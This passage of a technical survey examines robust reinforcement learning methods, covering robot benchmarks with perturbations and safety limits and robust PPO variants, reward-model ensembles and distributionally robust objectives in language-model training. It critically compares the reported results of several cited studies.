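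A plausible reason is that these changes have overlapping effects. A policy that reacts smoothly to a wrong observation may also recover better from a wrong motor command. But almost all of this evidence comes from Hopper, and the ranking depends on how strong each perturbation is, so the results don't establish a general ranking of the methods. They are still a good reason to test a method on more than its intended target.

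Chen and colleagues used nine further configurations on two tasks to test changes singly and in combination. The Hopper settings follow a humanoid robot project. They alter friction, mass and motor strength, and add random pushes, motor noise and delays of one or two steps. The settings for the second task, in which an arm pushes an object, follow an earlier robotics study and vary masses, damping, sensor noise and control timing. The methods tested were the strongest online method, ATLA-SA, and the strongest offline one, RORL, which smooths its values and policy around observed states. With all changes combined, both fell below half of their nominal scores, a larger drop than any single change caused.

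Changes in dynamics reduced scores the most in both tasks. On Hopper, delays alone reduced the score by about two thirds, because a balancing robot that reacts late falls over. In the pushing task, moving the goal reduced the score by about a quarter. Changing one parameter at a time can therefore be a misleading test of whether a policy is ready for a real robot, where several errors usually occur together.

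### High task scores with broken safety limits

Chen and colleagues also compared five PPO-based methods in Isaac Lab, a simulator that runs many robots in parallel on GPUs. The two tasks were opening a drawer with a robot arm and walking with a humanoid. They trained each method with three seeds for roughly 150 million interactions per task, then ran 128 episodes per test condition.

In the drawer task, an episode is successful if the drawer opens by more than 30 centimetres, and safe if the total joint-limit cost stays within a budget. PPO with domain randomisation succeeded in 99.6% of episodes but exceeded the budget in every episode. SPiDR trains in randomised simulators and raises the estimated safety cost wherever their predictions of the next state differ. SPiDR-PPO matched the success rate of PPO with domain randomisation and stayed within the budget in 84% of episodes.

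The success rate alone would not have shown this difference. The randomised policy had no cost limit in its training objective, so the result does not show that randomisation made PPO unsafe. A fairer test of SPiDR's robustness mechanism would compare SPiDR with randomised PPO trained under the same cost limit but without the disagreement penalty.

On the humanoid, the two policies with the highest task scores stayed upright in only about a quarter of episodes with delayed actions. SPiDR-PPO survived these delays most often. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of each method's mechanism, because the training data also differed. Ordinary PPO and RAMU-PPO trained on the nominal simulator, while the other three methods trained under randomised conditions. The listed randomisation for PPO on the humanoid consists of sensor noise and pushes, with no delays.

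### How little the benchmark reveals about robust Bellman targets

Among the online methods, only RAMU-PPO builds the worst case over transitions into the value target, and it appears only in the two Isaac Lab tasks. It also adds a cost limit and trains without randomised conditions, so no comparison with PPO or the other robust methods isolates the effect of the Bellman target.

Only one method in the main comparison, robust fitted Q-iteration, has an explicit robust Bellman update, and it learns offline. Chen and colleagues report its best checkpoint but the final checkpoint of other methods. They leave it out of the paired analysis because they have no matched base algorithm for it. The library does not include RNAC-PPO, worst-case-aware PPO, or EWoK. The 10.3-point lead is therefore evidence about a broad collection of robust methods, and it could be much the same if robust Bellman targets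 had no effect.

A direct test would train PPO once with an ordinary target and once with a robust one, using the same random simulator, number of interactions and advantage estimator. A third run could subtract a constant penalty from every target to check whether any lower target gives the same benefit. This control is especially important for RNAC-PPO because its metric-based penalty is already almost constant.

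### Other benchmarks and the choice of score

Two earlier benchmarks offer different tasks but compare fewer methods. RRLS (Zouitine et al., 2024) concentrates on continuous control, while Robust-Gymnasium (Gu et al., 2025) covers a broader range of control and robotics tasks. Chen et al. compare them as follows.

| Benchmark | Robust methods tested | Kinds of change, out of four | Delays | Changed scenes or goals | Combined changes |
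|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRLS | 4 | 2 | No | No | Partly |
| Robust-Gymnasium | 4 | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| RobustRLlib | 17 | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

RobustRLlib covers changes to observations, actions, transitions, and rewards or costs. This wider coverage helps to find weaknesses that a method's own experiments missed. A narrower benchmark could be just as useful for studying robust Bellman operators if it specified one uncertainty set, trained every method against it, and searched that set for the worst return.

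RobustRLlib's main results are averaged over the configurations of each parameter, then over parameters and tasks. They do not include such a search. An average can favour a policy with a poor worst case, as the earlier choice between a fast and a slow route showed. A group of methods can therefore increase its average lead while its worst result gets worse.

How studies combine training runs can also hide failures. Wang and colleagues report the interquartile mean for EWoK, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results. This is a sensible summary of typical performance and makes comparisons less sensitive to a few unusual runs. But if one training run in five produces a policy that falls over when the floor changes, the interquartile mean can be the same as if that run had been only slightly below average.

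## Robust PPO in language-model training

When PPO trains a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action appends one token (a word or part of a word), which determines the next state exactly. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) therefore places the uncertainty in the reward. As in a deterministic simulator, a Kullback–Leibler or chi-square ball around the transition would change nothing. A total variation ball would include transitions that replace the text with different text, an error no one expects. Transitions are uncertain when a user replies or a search returns results, but none of the methods below puts an uncertainty set around them.

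Rewards can be wrong in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which one they prefer. PPO then maximises the reward model's score, usually minus a Kullback–Leibler penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If training goes on too long, the score keeps rising while response quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. In mathematics and science training, a program compares the final answer with a reference answer, which may be wrong.

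### A robust Bellman version of PPO

In *DVPO*, Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025) built a "robust Bellman PPO" as a baseline for their own method. Its critic has several heads that each estimate a value for every token. The algorithm takes the lowest estimate as the value of the state and trains the critic towards it. The same baseline appears in a follow-up, *DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026).

Both studies start from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, and label each question with the model's own most common answer out of five attempts. Zhu and colleagues kept a mathematics question if at least three answers agreed (31,209 of 39,000) and a science question if at least two did (10,075 of 26,529). When the most common answer is wrong, the label is wrong too, and training rewards the model for repeating the mistake.

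The table gives average accuracy in percent over seven benchmarks, four in mathematics and three in science and general knowledge.

| Model and training questions | Before training | PPO | Robust Bellman PPO | DVPO | DFPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 34.64 | 37.34 | 36.23 | 39.63 | 40.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 34.64 | 34.72 | 35.98 | 39.70 | 39.34 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 30.78 | 32.45 | 31.72 | 34.47 | 33.75 |

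DVPO's critic predicts a distribution of returns as 200 quantiles, with extra loss terms that narrow the lower tail and widen the upper tail. DFPO produces its return distribution with a network that gradually transforms random numbers into plausible returns. Both methods use the mean of the resulting advantages in PPO's policy update.

Robust Bellman PPO improved on the untrained model in all three settings but beat ordinary PPO only after mathematics training. The averages mostly reflect mathematics scores, because every method scored below 6% on each of the other three benchmarks. One of these, GPQA, normally offers four choices, so guessing would score 25%. The GPQA scores of 2 to 5% suggest that the test used open answers or that the scoring program could not read the format of many answers.

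### How reliable the differences are

After science training, ordinary PPO leads the robust version by 1.1 points, and 86% of that lead comes from AIME24, a contest with 30 problems. PPO scored 51.67% there and the robust version 45.00%. All the reported AIME24 scores are multiples of 1/60, which suggests two attempts per problem, so the difference is probably four answers out of 60. If those answers are independent and the success rate is near one half, each score has a standard error of about 6.5 points.

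The DVPO study reports no repeated training runs. In the DFPO study, Zhu and colleagues trained DFPO with four random seeds and got averages from 39.74% to 40.25%, the highest of which they used in their main comparison. They did not repeat PPO or the robust baseline. Between the two papers, the averages after mathematics training changed for some other baselines, including two methods without a critic. Reinforce++ rose from 36.65% to 38.10% and Dr. GRPO from 36.75% to 38.23%. These changes, whether from new training or new scoring, are larger than any gap between PPO and its robust version.

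The robust baseline's 21 scores, seven in each of three settings, are identical to two decimal places in the DVPO and DFPO papers, but the papers describe the method differently. The DVPO paper describes a minimum over heads, and the DFPO paper describes a minimum over 200 predicted values, which would be much more pessimistic. If the estimates had independent normal errors, the lowest of three would average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 200 about 2.75. Two separate sets of runs would almost never agree on all 21 scores, so both descriptions presumably refer to the same runs, and it is unclear which one is correct.

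The difference affects what the critic learns. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the 200 values are quantiles of the return. The lowest quantile is then 0 whenever the chance of a wrong answer exceeds 0.5%, as it does for nearly every unfinished answer. A critic trained towards the lowest quantile would predict about 0 everywhere and could not distinguish a promising start from a hopeless one.

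Researchers' comparisons are also likely to favour their own methods. Zhu and colleagues tried several risk-interval weights for DVPO after science training and scored them on the same seven benchmarks. The main comparison uses a weight of 0.1, which scored highest at 39.63%. Weights of 0, 0.05 and 0.2 scored 36.44%, 36.97% and 37.41%, the first two below ordinary PPO. If Zhu and colleagues chose the weight from these scores, part of DVPO's lead comes from that selection. The DFPO tables leave out DVPO, which did better than DFPO in two of the three settings above.

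### Whether excessive pessimism explains the results

Zhu and colleagues argue that taking the minimum filters out estimates that are too high. This makes the critic's targets less noisy and training more stable, but the policy loses information about promising answers, becomes too conservative and generalises poorly.

The benchmark results only partly support this explanation. After science training, the robust version beat PPO on the science tests (3.56% against 2.76%) and lost on the mathematics tests (60.74% against 63.27%), as predicted. After mathematics training, it beat PPO on the mathematics tests and, in the DVPO paper, narrowly on the science tests too (3.22% against 3.16%). The DFPO paper gives PPO a higher score on the science tests, 3.34%, which puts PPO ahead.

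The dialogue experiment, in which a reward model scored the assistant's replies in phone-call conversations, fits the explanation less well. Robust Bellman PPO had a stable training loss and what the authors call an "optimistic reward trajectory", but on unfamiliar tasks its replies were long and incoherent, and they broke the required format too often to be scored. A high training reward combined with unusable replies looks like overoptimisation, since a policy that was merely too cautious should have stayed close to the starting model. The stable loss doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the critic fits its own targets.

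The DFPO paper reports per-token advantages for one response to an astronomy question. Under ordinary PPO they average 0.010, with a maximum of 0.757. Under the robust version they average 3.308 and range from $-5.312$ to 19.125. As the section on policy updates explained, a critic that undervalues states would produce such a high average, so the critic's pessimism did not make the advantages pessimistic.

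If an answer earns 0 or 1, correct values lie between 0 and 1, and no advantage can exceed 1. An advantage of 19 would suggest a more basic fault, because the critic's values would have to be far outside that range. Zhu and colleagues describe "severe instability" in these estimates, which contradicts the earlier account of a stable but overcautious critic. Normalising the advantages would not remove the erratic differences between tokens. These numbers come from a single response, so they cannot show how often the critic failed.

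The DFPO paper also offers a different explanation for the format errors, that the robust baseline learns from whole responses and gives too little guidance on individual tokens. But the DVPO paper says this baseline assigns several values to every token. Ordinary PPO assigns only one value per token, yet its replies could be scored. BAPO and FlowRL also had format errors, though neither uses a robust Bellman target, so the minimum in that target may not be the main cause.

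Ordinary PPO's dialogue score rose from 86.3% before training to 88.8% after 250 steps, then fell to 61.5% after 1,000 steps. DFPO's score stayed between 86.5% and 87.3% at every reported checkpoint. DFPO was much more stable, but stopping PPO at 250 steps would have given a better score than any of these DFPO checkpoints.

### What a worst case over label errors would look like

Taking the minimum over critic heads does not protect against wrong labels, because all the heads learn from the same labels. We can instead use the reward intervals from the section on uncertain rewards. Suppose an answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise, and the label is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$. The worst-case expected reward is then $1-\epsilon$ for a matching answer and 0 for any other. If $\epsilon$ is the same for all questions, every reward is multiplied by $1-\epsilon$,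 so the best policy does not change.

Using the worst case helps when some labels are more doubtful than others. For example, we might set $\epsilon$ to 0.1 when all five votes agree and to 0.5 when only three do. An answer that matches the label would then earn 0.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so PPO would learn less from the doubtful question. It would still train the model toward the labelled answer on both questions, so this limits the influence of bad labels but does not correct them. Robust Bellman PPO does not use the vote counts.

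### The lowest of several reward models

An older method takes the minimum over reward models instead of over critics. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. If four models score a response 2 and the fifth scores it $-1$, the mean is 1.4, the minimum is $-1$, and the mean minus half the variance is 0.68.

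Unlike a pessimistic critic, a lower reward for a suspicious response lowers the advantage of the tokens in it.

Coste and colleagues measured quality with a much larger "gold" reward model instead of human judges, following Gao and colleagues. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model seven billion, and the reward models in the main PPO experiment 44 million each. In the noisy version, 25% of the preference labels were wrong. The minimum and the variance penalty both reduced overoptimisation under PPO but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a Kullback–Leibler penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final quality considerably. The main PPO curves average three seeds, and most of the other PPO comparisons use one.

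Hahami and colleagues show how these rules relate to a worst case. Let nature choose a new distribution over the reward of a response, at a cost of $\beta$ per unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution $p$ that the reward models suggest. The worst-case reward is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb E_{p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

This value approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the minimum as $\beta$ goes to zero. For the five scores above, it is 1.32 at $\beta=10$, 0.43 at $\beta=1$ and $-0.84$ at $\beta=0.1$. If the reward has a normal distribution, this value equals the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance.

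Hahami and colleagues recommend this last formula as a default and, for simplicity, set $\beta$ equal to the coefficient of the policy's Kullback–Leibler penalty. With the coefficient of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, the formula gives the example response a reward of $-70.6$, although no model scored it below $-1$. The exact expression gives $-0.98$. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes, and the example shows why they usually need separate values. Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly, with a relative error of about 71% for five models and normal errors.

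The main weakness of ensembles is that their members share mistakes. If all five models overrate long answers, the lowest score for a long answer is still too high. Hahami and colleagues cite 2024 results by Eisenstein and colleagues showing that the minimum could do worse than the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compares three separate reward models with one model that has three output heads. PPO reached similar gold reward with either, and the shared model requires less computation. But heads on a shared network are probably more likely to share errors.

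### Robustness to different prompts

A language model may receive different prompts in use than in training. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, therefore put a total variation ball around the prompt distribution. In the Markov decision process, this makes the distribution of starting states uncertain while the transitions stay fixed.

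For each batch, the algorithm finds the worst-case weights within the ball and scales PPO's rewards or advantages by them. In a batch of ten prompts with a radius of 0.1, the prompt with the best result loses all its weight and the one with the worst result counts double. At a radius of 0.4, the worst prompt has half the total weight. Mandal and colleagues train the reward model in the same way, giving more weight to the preference pairs it predicts worst. Some of those pairs are hard and others are mislabeled, so a large radius can make the reward model fit the wrong labels.

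The table shows accuracy in percent, with standard errors, for a two-billion-parameter model. The policies were trained with rewards from the reward model of the same radius.

| Radius | Reward model on RewardBench | PPO policy on HHH Alignment | PPO policy on MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not robust | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 66.9 ± 0.5 | 59.9 ± 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 68.1 ± 0.3 | 61.6 ± 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 66.2 ± 0.7 | 59.5 ± 0.4 |
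| 0.4 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 67.1 ± 0.3 | 59.6 ± 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 66.4 ± 0.3 | 59.6 ± 0.2 |

A radius of 0.1 improved PPO by one to two points on both unfamiliar test sets, but a radius of 0.2 did not. At a radius of 1, the reward model did no better than guessing, yet the policy trained on it scored almost the same as one trained with ordinary PPO. PPO had only 5,000 training examples and may have changed the policy too little for this test to show much about robust training.

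Mandal and colleagues also report that, in a single run, a radius of 0.1 raised PPO's score on reasoning from 45.9% to 55.9%. The gain came entirely from one subset, which makes up half of the score and rose from 14.1% to 38.3%. The other six subsets all fell, so the gain is not evidence of better reasoning in general.

Gains were larger with direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model. On MT Bench, a radius of 0.4 raised accuracy from 61.1% to 64.4%. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes related work that puts Wasserstein balls around the preference data to make the policy robust to changes in what people prefer.

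### Worst-case reward and worst-case regret

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put the uncertainty set around the reward model itself. For each prompt, nature can change the rewards of all possible responses by a total of at most $\delta$. To lower the policy's expected reward as much as possible, nature spends the whole budget on the most likely response. The robust policy therefore maximises

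$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,\hat r(y)-\delta\max_y\pi(y),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score. The penalty depends only on how concentrated the policy is, whether it concentrates on the best response or the worst.

Wang and colleagues propose minimising worst-case regret instead. Regret is how much less reward the policy earns than the best policy would under the same rewards. Suppose three responses have scores of 1, 0.8 and 0, and $\delta=0.5$. Maximising the worst-case reward splits the probability evenly between the top two. Minimising the worst-case regret gives them 70% and 30%, because moving probability from the first to the second reduces regret only if the second is actually better.

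The experiments tested the methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, using five seeds and a larger reward model as the gold standard. GRPO, one of the baselines, replaces PPO's critic with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. The table shows the highest gold reward during training and the training reward at that point, both as improvements over the starting model.

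| Method | Peak gold reward | Training reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Mean of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Mean minus a variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case regret, basic version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Worst-case regret, refined version | 1.43 | 2.53 |

Optimizing worst-case reward gave the poorest results, which supports the criticism that worst-case methods are too cautious more strongly than the robust Bellman experiments do. But the basic regret method also failed to beat PPO. The refined version spreads its correction over several sampled responses and enlarges the budget as the policy moves away from its starting point. Wang and colleagues tuned its settings on separate prompts with a stronger reward model as the judge, which a developer without a trusted judge could not do.

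Wang and colleagues' poor results for ensembles do not necessarily contradict Coste and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Coste and colleagues mainly compared final quality after a fixed amount of training, which favors methods that avoid a later decline. Wang and colleagues compared each run at its best point, as if every method had been stopped at the ideal moment. An ensemble with a lower peak can still be the safer choice for someone who cannot tell when to stop training.

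Wang and colleagues also prove that, when the reward model ranks all responses correctly, minimising worst-case regret gives at least as much true reward as maximising worst-case reward. In that case, however, always choosing the top-ranked response would give even more true reward, and no robustness would be necessary. The theorem doesn't cover overoptimisation, which happens when the policy finds responses that the reward model ranks too highly.
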